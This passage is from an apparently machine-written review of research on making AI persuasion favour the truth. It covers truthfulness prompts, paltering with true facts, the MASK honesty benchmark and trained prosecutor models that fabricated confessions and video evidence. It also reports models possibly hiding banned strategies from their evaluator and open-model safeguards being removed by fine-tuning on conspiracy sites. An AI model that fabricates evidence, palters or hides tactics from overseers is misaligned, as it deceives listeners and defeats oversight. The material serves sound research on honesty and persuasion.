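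Developers can also check whether the user's opinion changes the evidence the model offers. Batista and Griffiths give the example of one user asking whether films are getting longer "or is it just me?" and another asking the same about films getting shorter. A sycophantic chatbot will tend to agree with both. An impartial one should give both users the same facts about running times, though it should still change its answer if one of them supplies good evidence. A model that gives everyone the same wrong answer would also pass this test.

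## Truthfulness instructions and honesty training

The simplest way to give true claims an advantage is to tell the model to be truthful. Costello and colleagues tried this in their third experiment on conspiracy theories, which had 818 participants. They used the standard GPT-4o and the same design as in the second experiment, but no longer allowed the model to invent evidence. For both bunking and debunking, the new instructions still told the model to persuade, but said that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments".

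Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. Bunking raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in the second experiment. The truth advantage was therefore 6.4 points, whereas it was almost zero in the two earlier experiments with GPT-4o.

Participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second, so comparisons between the two experiments are less reliable than comparisons within one. The 6.4 points come from a comparison between randomly assigned groups within the third experiment. A drift toward disbelief of 1 or 2 points, as in the control groups of the 2024 study, would reduce the advantage to between 2 and 4 points.

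### Changing sides and arguing less convincingly

Bunking became weaker partly because the model didn't always argue for the theory. It did so in 85% of the bunking conversations, down from 97%. In many of the others, it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Conversations in which it didn't argue its assigned side lowered belief by 14.4 points on average, about as much as deliberate debunking did.

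When the model did argue for the theory, it was also less convincing, with 64% of the effect it had without the rule. The published figures imply that these conversations raised belief by about 8 points. Weaker arguments therefore account for about 4 points of the total fall of about 7, and failures to argue the assigned side account for about 3. On this estimate, the weaker arguments mattered at least as much as those failures, although Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the failures.

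*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced a test of whether models attempt to persuade people on harmful topics. Its automated evaluator judged which side the model had argued, and agreed with human coders 84% of the time. The evaluator used only the model's first substantive reply, so it would have missed any later change of sides.

Comparing only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions could also skew the result, because the model may have abandoned the theories with the least true evidence behind them, leaving an easier set for bunking. To correct for this, the researchers estimated for each debunking conversation whether the model would have argued for that theory if asked, and dropped the conversations where it would not. In the matched comparison, bunking was still 3.1 points weaker than debunking, but the 95% interval runs from almost zero to 6.1, and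 a drift of 1.5 points could also explain the whole gap. The evidence that the instruction gave true claims an advantage is good overall, but weak for conversations in which the model kept to its assigned side.

### Checking the claims

The researchers used language models to check whether GPT-4o had followed the rule. One model split GPT-4o's messages into factual claims, discarded those too vague to check, and identified which side each claim supported. Another, Perplexity's Sonar, searched the web and scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The researchers counted a claim as clearly false if it scored below 40, and included only claims that supported the assigned side.

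| Version of GPT-4o | Clearly false claims when bunking | Clearly false claims when debunking | Effect of bunking (points) | Effect of debunking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, allowed to invent evidence | 26.5% | 11.8% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard, allowed to invent evidence | 22.8% | 4.5% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 5.9% | 4.0% | 4.6 | 11.0 |

An automated checker may rate some claims too harshly, for example when a true but suggestive fact appears mostly on web pages that debunk a theory built on it. That would inflate the share of false claims in every bunking group, so it is unlikely to explain the fall from 22.8% to 5.9%. GPT-4o could evidently detect many of its earlier false claims, since it left most of them out when told to be truthful, but the instruction can't remove errors that the model doesn't detect.

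The weaker arguments are harder to explain. Conversations contained about 12 checkable claims with or without the rule, so the model did not run short of material. With the rule, it made roughly two fewer false claims per conversation, and its effect when arguing for the theory fell by about 4 points. Perhaps the invented claims were the most important ones. In the second experiment, one participant was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

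However, the most accurate quarter of the bunking conversations in that experiment raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average. This suggests that bunking didn't depend on invented evidence, and that the truthfulness rule may also have made the model argue less forcefully or add more caveats. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the accurate conversations may have been about theories with more true evidence behind them.

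### Misleading with true statements

Costello and colleagues describe the remaining bunking effect as paltering. The model could no longer make up evidence, but it could still emphasise suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put true statements side by side to imply something false. The researchers distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion it supports.

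Statements that would each pass a fact-check can together make a Moon landing hoax sound plausible. For example, the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, the astronauts' photographs show no stars, and NASA probably erased its original tapes of the first Moon walk. A fair account would add that a camera set for a sunlit surface can't capture faint stars, that copies of the broadcast survive, and that astronauts brought back rocks that scientists around the world have studied.

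Paltering is hard to police because there is no false sentence to flag. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured a mild form of it in 12 models, using 160 invented scenarios such as a bank describing a financial product to a customer. Each scenario supplied three facts in favour of a decision and three against. The model wrote one summary under neutral instructions and another as an employee of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. It was never instructed to mislead anyone.

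Even with a goal, the models included about 99% of both the favourable and the unfavourable facts, but the goal changed how they presented those facts. It raised the chance that a favourable fact would come before an unfavourable one by about 11 percentage points on average. It also shifted the wording toward the institution's side by an amount equal to about one fact in five moving from neutral to favourable. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900".

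All 12 models shifted their wording significantly, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had one of the smallest overall changes. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably more neutral. These results probably understate how much a model can mislead by choosing facts, because leaving out one of only six facts would be easy to notice, while a model arguing about the Kennedy assassination can choose from thousands. The scores also describe only the text, so they don't show how much the changes would affect readers' beliefs.

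Better-informed models will make fewer accidental errors, but they will also have more true facts to choose from. A model that never lies could therefore become better at misleading people as it gains knowledge.

### Honesty and accuracy

A model is accurate if its beliefs are correct, and honest if its statements match its beliefs. A model's "belief" is the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it toward another. Honesty favours the truth only if the model is also accurate, because an honest but misinformed model will argue for the falsehoods it believes. An accurate model that isn't honest will argue for whatever it is told to.

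*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy. It first asks a model neutral questions to establish its belief about a fact, then gives it a prompt that pressures it to say otherwise, such as a request to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, whether or not that belief is correct. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of the benchmark's six kinds of prompt asks for disinformation outright.

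The benchmark has about 1,500 such cases. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of them, Grok 2 in 63.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that models didn't automatically become more honest as they became more knowledgeable.

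Ren and colleagues also added an instruction to be honest and truthful before the prompt that applied the pressure. This raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12 and 9 percentage points, but the models still lied often. Changing the models' internal representations to resemble those produced by honest prompts raised the scores by 7 and 13 points.

The truthfulness instruction in the conspiracy experiment may have worked better partly because the researchers wrote all of the model's instructions and removed the competing permission to invent evidence. A propagandist would keep that permission and leave out the truthfulness instruction. Costello and colleagues present their instruction as a proof of concept, not as protection against determined misuse.

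MASK counts only false statements as lies, not evasive answers or refusals, so it can't detect paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. A model could get a perfect honesty score and still promote a conspiracy theory with carefully chosen facts.

### GPT-5.2 under instructions to mislead

If training makes a model truthful, the effect might survive instructions to lie. GPT-5.2's behaviour in the fourth conspiracy experiment looks like an example. It was told to argue for the theory and allowed to invent evidence, but it argued for the theory in only 21% of conversations, argued against it in 63% and refused in 16%. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points, so GPT-5.2's truth advantage would have been 14 points even if it had not changed beliefs at all when told to debunk the theory.

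Under the bunking instructions, 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were clearly false, compared with 41% to 89% for the other three models. By the paper's definition, this percentage covers only claims that supported the conspiracy. If it was calculated that way, GPT-5.2 rarely made clearly false claims even when arguing for a conspiracy.

This asymmetry comes mostly from what GPT-5.2 was willing to argue. The experiment shows little about how persuasive it would have been for a falsehood if it had tried, because it argued for the theory in only about 35 conversations. (Whether a model *should* turn down such requests is a separate question, taken up later.)

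OpenAI's written policy doesn't explain the behaviour. The *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to act, and this version appeared about six weeks before GPT-5.2. It tells models not to lie, either by making false statements or by withholding important information, but lets developers and users override this with explicit instructions. It also tells models to comply with developers' requests "without trying to police the truth", and permits most persuasion on request. GPT-5.2 argued for the other side even though it had explicit permission to invent evidence.

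The same document also has a rule, which developers can't override, against affirming or escalating ungrounded beliefs that could lead to distress. GPT-5.2 may have applied this rule to people who half-believed in a secret plot, but that is speculation.

Another possible explanation is OpenAI's training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the first model in the series, describes training to reduce factual errors and flattery. The company also gave the model impossible tasks, such as answering a question about a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. GPT-5's reasoning version gave deceptive answers about missing images 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3, and its factual claims contained errors 65% less often.

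OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the safety approach for GPT-5.2 was largely the same, but it defines deception as misreporting the model's own reasoning or actions, which differs from arguing for a falsehood on request. It also reports that GPT-5.2 was at first more likely than earlier models to make up answers about missing images, partly because some prompts required a specific format, such as a single whole number. In those cases, the model prioritized following instructions over acknowledging that it lacked the information. GPT-5.2 therefore didn't generally put truth before instructions, and something more specific may have affected how it handled conspiracy theories.

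Post-training can change how often a model lies. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research compared GPT-5 with a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions without the usual safety training. Given a goal that made lying useful, GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs and the helpful-only version in 93%. When the instructions stressed the goal more, the rates were 21% and 99%. This comparison doesn't separate honesty training from the rest of the safety training, and it doesn't measure persuasion.

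Safety work aimed at persuasion is a rival explanation. FAR.AI, a research organisation that took part in the conspiracy experiments, had told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that their models would readily try to persuade people on harmful topics. According to its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, GPT-5 and other models released afterward made far fewer such attempts. If OpenAI trained its models to refuse harmful persuasion, GPT-5.2 could have learned to avoid promoting conspiracy theories without becoming more honest in general.

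The timing doesn't fit this explanation perfectly. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 almost never tried to persuade simulated users of clearly harmful ideas, such as terrorism. But on conspiracy theories and undermining human control of AI, it refused only about 15–20% of the time. GPT-5.2 came out soon after with a similar safety approach, yet it did not argue for the conspiracy theory in 79% of conversations.

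The prompts may explain the difference. In their published example prompts, Kowal and colleagues asked for persuasion without mentioning invented evidence, whereas Costello and colleagues explicitly allowed it. An open invitation to lie could have led GPT-5.2 to treat the task as suspect. If so, a more innocent-looking request might still get it to promote conspiracies, perhaps through statements that are true but misleading. Small changes also affect some other models. On clearly harmful topics, Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one.

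No published study appears to have isolated the effect of honesty or anti-hallucination training on persuasion. In the nearest comparison, two versions of GPT-4o that were allowed to invent evidence were about equally persuasive. But the standard safeguards did little to stop GPT-4o from lying, so the comparison doesn't show what stronger honesty training would do.

Researchers could test the effect of honesty training directly by giving it to only one of two copies of a model, then having both argue for true and false claims with real listeners. They would need to report how often each copy argued its assigned side separately from how much it changed listeners' beliefs when it did. They should also test instructions to make only true statements, since a model that has learned not to lie may still mislead people with facts.

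## Rewarding only belief change toward the truth

Honesty training works on a model's statements. A developer could instead train on the effect those statements have, by rewarding a model when its listeners move toward the truth and penalising it when they move away. As an algorithm, this is short:

1. Pick a claim whose truth value the developer knows. Let $y$ be $+1$ if the claim is true and $-1$ if it is false, and keep $y$ from the model.
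2. Ask a listener how likely the claim is to be true, from 0 to 1, and call the answer $b_0$.
3. Have the model discuss the claim with the listener, with or without an assigned side.
4. Ask the listener again and call the answer $b_1$.
5. Give the model the reward $r = y\,(b_1 - b_0)$, and adjust it so that high-reward conversations become more likely.

If step 3 assigns the true and false sides equally often, the average reward equals half the truth advantage $A$ defined earlier. The model can raise this reward by arguing better for true claims, arguing worse for false ones, or refusing to argue for false ones. If the model can choose its own side, it can also argue against the false claims.

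The model has to judge for itself which claims are true. If it gives a claim probability $p$, its expected reward is $(2p-1)(b_1-b_0)$, so it does best by pushing the listener as far as possible even when $p$ is only 0.55. (Rewards for calibrated beliefs, discussed later, are meant to fix this overshooting.)

The reward also doesn't depend on how the model changed the listener's belief. In this invented example, the true claim is that sound travels faster through water than through air, and the false claim is the reverse.

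| Claim | The model's argument | Belief before | Belief after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Real measurements that support it | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| True | An invented navy experiment that supports it | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| False | An invented navy experiment that supports it | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| False | Real measurements that rebut it | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 |

Fabricated evidence for a true claim gets the same reward as equally convincing real evidence. If the invented experiment were slightly more convincing than the real measurements, training would favour it. The listener would end up with a true belief about sound and a false one about the experiment, and the model would have practised a skill that works equally well for false claims.

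### Prosecutors who invented evidence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how serious this problem is. It uses persuasion games from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which were built from transcripts of trials between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In each game, one model plays the prosecutor and has three rounds to persuade another model, which plays a juror, to convict. Fabrication is fairly easy to spot because each game has a fixed list of evidence, and any witness or document not on the list is made up.

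The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small open models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The juror was a larger Qwen model whose initial belief in the defendant's guilt was either 50% (the "neutral" juror) or 10% (the "stubborn" one). Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutors on 1,121 trials and kept 100 for testing. The reward was the rise in the juror's belief in guilt, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

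A language model then checked which of 42 persuasion strategies the arguments used. The researchers classed 11 of these strategies as misaligned, including giving false information, misrepresenting real evidence, and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what probability or verdict to reach.

After 100 training steps, the 4B model moved the stubborn juror's belief by 0.86 on average, up from 0.49. The 8B model went from 0.37 to 0.86. Both were close to 0.90, the largest possible shift from a starting belief of 10%. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six, and the number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by over 25%. The trained models also fabricated more in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

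In one trial, two men stood accused of stealing a sailor's clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45%. The prosecutor then produced a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a public house, neither of which was on the list. (The video would have been remarkable in any trial held before 1914.)

The prosecutor's instructions told it to be honest about what it presented, but that alone did not keep it honest during this training. However, the juror had little reason to doubt the video, because it had been told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was "always true". Fabrication may work less well on listeners who are free to be suspicious.

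Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games to see which strategies were associated with larger belief shifts, adjusting for differences between cases, models and prompts. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies with the strongest associations, but logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. The reward didn't distinguish logical argument from those three, so training could reinforce whichever effective strategy was easiest to find.

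Some of the fabrications were not deliberate lies. The researchers collected fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. Claims from later stages were easier to recognise as false, but later models were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same claims. All the models made more mistakes when they answered mid-trial as the prosecutor than when they looked at the evidence from outside the trial. Training for persuasion seems to have made the models worse at telling whether a claim was true, as well as more willing to fabricate.

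In these games, the prosecution benefits from a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, so this experiment did not test the truth-signed reward. Under that reward, a prosecutor would lose points for getting an innocent person convicted.

The result is still informative, because for a true claim the truth-signed reward is the same as the one Wei and colleagues used. A prosecutor facing a guilty defendant would have the same reason to invent a confession, and one who decided the defendant was innocent could get just as much reward by inventing an alibi. The sign changes which conclusions the model argues for but doesn't remove the incentive to fabricate. This would be fairly easy to test because the original transcripts include verdicts that could supply the sign, although an eighteenth-century verdict is an imperfect guide to guilt.

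### Penalising bad methods

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to keep the prosecutors honest. The mildest was guidance, which defined all 42 strategies in the prompt and banned the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, guidance reduced the use of misaligned strategies by 6% in the 4B model and 14% in the 8B model. They then added clean demonstrations, training the models to imitate 614 games in which the prosecutor had used no misaligned strategy. With demonstrations from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 45% in the 4B model and 16% in the 8B model.

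Most of this effect faded once the models trained on belief shift. They sometimes used strategies in their arguments that they had identified as banned in their written reasoning. The models trained on GPT-5.4-mini's games still used somewhat fewer banned strategies than the others.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that appeared in a game, so using another was worthwhile only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 0.3. The table shows the results with the stubborn juror. The first row comes from runs with a different prompt and half as many training steps, so comparisons with it are rough.

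| Training | Change in misaligned strategies (4B, 8B) | Change in size of belief shift (4B, 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift only | More than +25% | About +76%, +132% |
| With penalty and guidance | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
| With penalty, guidance and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

The penalty cut misaligned strategies by more than half, but the models gained much less persuasive power. Much of the original gain evidently depended on methods the penalty discouraged. The demonstrations seem to have helped by giving the models better legitimate arguments to build on.

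Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe. Distortion, which includes fabrication, was harder to remove. One reason may be that the penalty depended on how many different strategies a prosecutor used, not how often they used each one. A prosecutor who had already invented one witness could invent five more without increasing the penalty. Penalizing each fabricated claim might work better, but the researchers did not test that.

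The same language model played the juror, applied the penalty and measured the result, so the prosecutors could have learned to hide misaligned strategies from it instead of giving them up. Human reviewers checked 30 games, including some by models trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts, which offers some reassurance.

The researchers also taught the prosecutors to detect fabricated claims. Their accuracy became nearly perfect, but they used almost as many misaligned strategies as before. Training with the penalty made the models behave better but did not improve their detection much. This suggests that a model may keep making things up even when it can tell that it is doing so.

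A fuller version of the truth-signed reward would include such a penalty:

$$r = y\,(b_1 - b_0) - \lambda m$$

Here $m$ is the number of misaligned strategies or fabricated claims, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. Open conversation has no fixed list of evidence, so a fact-checker would have to do the counting, and it would miss paltering. Another option is to let an opposing model expose the fabrications, as in the debates discussed in the next section.

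### Rewards that include the truth

A form of the truth-signed reward already exists under the name "belief misalignment". *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure deception by its effect on the listener. In the paper's main training task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The seller knows whether the house has each of five features, such as a garage or a garden, and the buyer doesn't. A language model estimates the buyer's beliefs before and after the conversation. Belief misalignment is the total distance between the buyer's beliefs and the truth after the conversation, minus the total distance before it, divided by the number of messages the seller sent.

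If the buyer believes with probability $b$ that the house has a garage, the distance from the truth is $1-b$ when there is a garage and $b$ when there isn't. In both cases, the distance shrinks by $y\,(b_1-b_0)$. Minimising belief misalignment is therefore the same as maximising the truth-signed reward summed over the five features, apart from the division by the number of messages.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 to minimise this measure. Its misalignment score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11, compared with 0.42 for the same model before training and 0.49 for Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Telling larger models to be truthful was less effective. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 0.33, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.75.

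The trained seller also scored lower on its task, averaging 0.40 compared with 0.53 for the instruction-tuned version. The paper describes this as no significant sacrifice, and scores do vary a lot between conversations, but the drop is about a quarter. Some loss is to be expected if buyers learn that the house has no garage.

Unlike a reward that checks statements, a reward based on beliefs also covers omissions and misleading hints. A seller who mentions the "ample parking" of a house without a garage may be telling the truth, but loses points if the buyer comes to believe the house has a garage. The reward could discourage fabricated evidence too, if the developer also measured beliefs about the evidence. In the Old Bailey games, the developer would ask the juror whether a handwritten confession exists as well as whether the defendant is guilty. The developer would then need a label for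 every supporting claim that mattered, which is practical for a fixed list of evidence but much harder for a conversation about vaccines.

The experiment leaves two large gaps. The seller knew the features of the house, so it only had to learn to share the truth, whereas a model arguing about an uncertain claim has to find the truth first. The buyer was also a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how the seller would affect people's beliefs.

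No published experiment seems to have trained a model by rewarding it for moving people's beliefs toward the truth and penalising it for moving them away. The closest is *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), which trained a model with a simulated listener and then tested it on people. The model answered trivia questions, and the listener accepted or rejected each answer. The listener was told to ignore its own knowledge and saw each response with the answer blanked out, so it had to rely on how confident the response sounded. Training favoured responses that led the listener to accept a right answer or reject a wrong one, and treated an accepted wrong answer as the worst outcome.

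Five people then judged answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model, before and after the training. The table excludes questions whose answers the judges already knew.

| Version of the model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 of 37 (84%) | 32 of 42 (76%) |
| After training | 30 of 37 (81%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |

The gap between the two acceptance rates grew from about 8 points to about 40. The whole increase came from wrong answers, which the trained model was more likely to hedge or replace with "I don't know", while its right answers were no more convincing than before. The test was small and the model is now old, but the result shows that a reward combining truth with a simulated listener's reaction can change which answers real people believe.

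### From simulated listeners to people

Researchers train with simulated listeners because reinforcement learning needs thousands of conversations. Simulated listeners can also report their beliefs after every message, which helps because a single score at the end of a conversation doesn't show which message earned it.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, used this in a method called PROBE-RPO. After each turn, they ask a copy of the simulated listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal. For each question, they subtract the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes". The reward for the turn is half the change in the average of the three results. The persuader never sees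 the questions or the answers. It also receives a reward at the end that depends mainly on whether the listener agrees.

The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios on subjects such as health care and personal finance, compared with 35.8% for the best version without turn-by-turn rewards and 25.8% for the best untrained model. *ToMAP* (2025) also used reinforcement learning to maximise a simulated listener's change of attitude, and neither method takes into account whether the claims are true.

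If a developer added a truth sign to PROBE-RPO by flipping all three questions for false claims, the model would earn points for failing to understand the listener's worries. It would be better to base the signed reward on a single question about whether the claim is true. The turn-by-turn rewards add up to the total change in belief, so their sum would still be proportional to $y\,(b_1-b_0)$.

All of these results depend on how well the simulation matches people, and the match can be poor. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind with whether it had changed real people's minds, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to whether the argument stayed on topic, and less to novelty and emotion. A persuader trained on such simulated listeners might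 learn to sound authoritative, which would make its fabrications score higher in the simulation without necessarily convincing people.

Training can also teach a model to exploit quirks of a machine listener that no person shares. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), models learned to describe an object so that a machine listener could find it. In under 1% of its descriptions, one model gave only coordinates, which the human speakers never did. But a persuader trained under stronger pressure could find more of these shortcuts.

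A developer can make the simulated listeners more varied. Cheng and colleagues trained persuaders on simulated jurors who followed different rules for updating their beliefs, including some who tended to stick to their first impression. These persuaders moved beliefs 2.5–12% further than those trained only on jurors who followed Bayes' rule, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. But the variety made them more persuasive in general, and the reward in these games did not depend on whether the defendant was guilty either.

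The developer could also test the simulation against data from real conversations, such as the records of people's changing beliefs in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), or train the model directly on human data. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) took pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained a model to prefer the one that had moved people further. To reward only belief change toward the truth, they would only have had to train the model to prefer the other argument whenever the claim was false.

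But in a test with 835 participants, this preference training added an effect of only 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 for an earlier stage in which the model imitated persuasive arguments. So people's recorded belief shifts may be too noisy, or the dataset too small, to teach a model much.

Live training with people looks expensive but possible. PROBE-RPO trained on 1,800 scenarios, with four conversations per scenario in each of two passes, for a total of 14,400 conversations. At ten minutes each, these would take 2,400 hours of participants' time. Even with a different person in each conversation, this would need less than a fifth as many people as the political persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. The ethical problem is harder, because early in training the model would still convince some people of falsehoods, and the researchers would have to correct those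 beliefs afterwards.

### Wrong labels and claims without labels

Random mistakes in the labels do limited damage. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels are wrong, and the mistakes are unrelated to the claim or the conversation, the expected reward is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times what it would be with perfect labels. With 10% of labels wrong, the expected reward shrinks by a fifth but still favors belief change toward the truth. The developer needs more conversations to get the same result.

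Systematic mistakes are much worse. If the labels are wrong about a whole subject, such as a drug whose side effects nobody has yet discovered, the model earns points for talking people out of a true belief. A capable model would also learn to predict the labellers' mistakes, since agreeing with the label pays better than being right. (Who should supply the labels is the subject of a later section.)

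Most claims that people argue about have no reliable label, so it matters what the model learns from those that do. It might learn to argue for whatever it believes is true, to argue for whatever fact-checkers would endorse, or to behave well only on questions that resemble a quiz. All three habits earn the same reward during training and lead to different behavior only on new claims, which nobody can easily check.

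Some evidence suggests that the effects of training transfer between subjects that do have labels. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested their trivia-trained model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Automated judges rated 55% of its answers as truthful, compared with 27% before training and 39% after training that rewarded correct answers and ignored the listener. However, it gave somewhat fewer informative answers. The penalties that Wei and colleagues used in criminal trials also reduced misaligned strategies when the models sold houses or gave nutrition advice.

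These results are encouraging, but someone knew the right answer in every case. A developer could get closer to the real problem by training a model on settled questions, having it argue about forecasts, and scoring it months later when the outcomes are known.

### A persuader with a reversible switch

Even if the training works, it may produce a dangerous model. On this objection, the truth-signed reward trains a general ability to persuade and a separate tendency to use it in favour of the truth, and someone else could reverse that tendency.

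Changing one sign in the training code would reverse the reward, so that the model learns to move beliefs away from the truth. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) already defines success as getting a listener model to accept a false fact in place of a true one. Anyone with the weights of a model trained to persuade people of the truth could continue its training on a goal like that. Dalmiere and colleagues showed that safeguards in open models are easy to remove. They began with a Llama model that others had altered to refuse less. It still refused their request for more persuasive text, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied.

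Someone without access to the weights could try to deceive the model instead. If the model argues as persuasively as it can for whatever it believes, a forged document that gives it a false belief would lead it to argue just as persuasively for the falsehood.

The main reply is that bad actors don't need this method. They can use published methods and small open models to train a persuader that is rewarded for any belief change, whether or not it is toward the truth. This is a good reply for small models, but it is weaker for the most capable ones, which only a few companies can train. If one of those companies made its best model much more persuasive in order to promote true beliefs, anyone who stole or jailbroke it would gain an ability they could not have built themselves.

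How much they would gain depends on what the model had learned. If it had become persuasive by finding the best evidence and explaining it clearly, much of that skill would be less useful for falsehoods about physics or medicine, where good evidence is scarce. If it had learned to invent confessions, that skill would work just as well for falsehoods. The penalty on fabrication therefore helps limit misuse as well as keep the model honest, though it helps less on political questions.

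Developers could measure the risk before releasing such a model. They could reverse the sign of the reward, train the model and a copy without the truth-signed training for the same short time, and compare how well the two then argue for falsehoods. If the truth-trained model did much better, that would mean its earlier training had already given it much of the skill needed for propaganda.

Developers could also avoid making the model more persuasive than it was before training. The truth advantage grows just as much when a model becomes less convincing about falsehoods as when it becomes more convincing about truths, and in *LACIE* the whole improvement came from the model becoming less convincing when its answers were wrong. A developer could stop rewarding shifts toward true claims once they were as large as those the original model produces, and keep the full penalty for shifts toward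 false ones. An attacker who reversed the switch would then gain little beyond what the original model could do. But the model would be no better than before at convincing people of truths they resist.

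## Debate and prover–verifier games

In debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge, and each can win by exposing the other's errors. The Old Bailey games had no such opponent, so the prosecutor could produce a surveillance video that a defence lawyer with the same list of evidence could have pointed out wasn't on it. If a lie is harder to defend than to refute, debate favours the truth even when both models argue only to win.

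### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game as a way to train models whose answers people can't check for themselves:

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the model that said the most useful true things.
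5. One model's gain is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning.

Only the training needs the whole game. A finished model can stop after step 2 and simply give its answer.

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of objections until it reaches a statement the judge can assess, without showing the judge a full list of arguments for each place.

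A mathematical example shows why this could work even when the debaters know far more than the judge. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them, but Alice must also give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and the process repeats. After about 30 steps they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. If both debate well, Alice wins exactly when her total is true.

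In general, if $H$ is the judge's verdict on question $q$ after the statements $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$, Alice can win whenever

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

This means that she can make an opening statement and then answer whatever Bob replies, until the judge agrees with her. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect players, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. They call this an analogy, since real debaters and judges make mistakes.

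In their one experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, which two debaters took turns revealing. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake any. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether the central assumption would hold for statements that are harder to fact-check, and whether people could judge debaters who were better than them at persuasion and deception.

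### Debate compared with a lone adviser

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it but hears no opponent. The assigned answer is correct half the time. The experiments on conspiracy theories and the paid quiz were in effect consultancies, though they weren't described that way.

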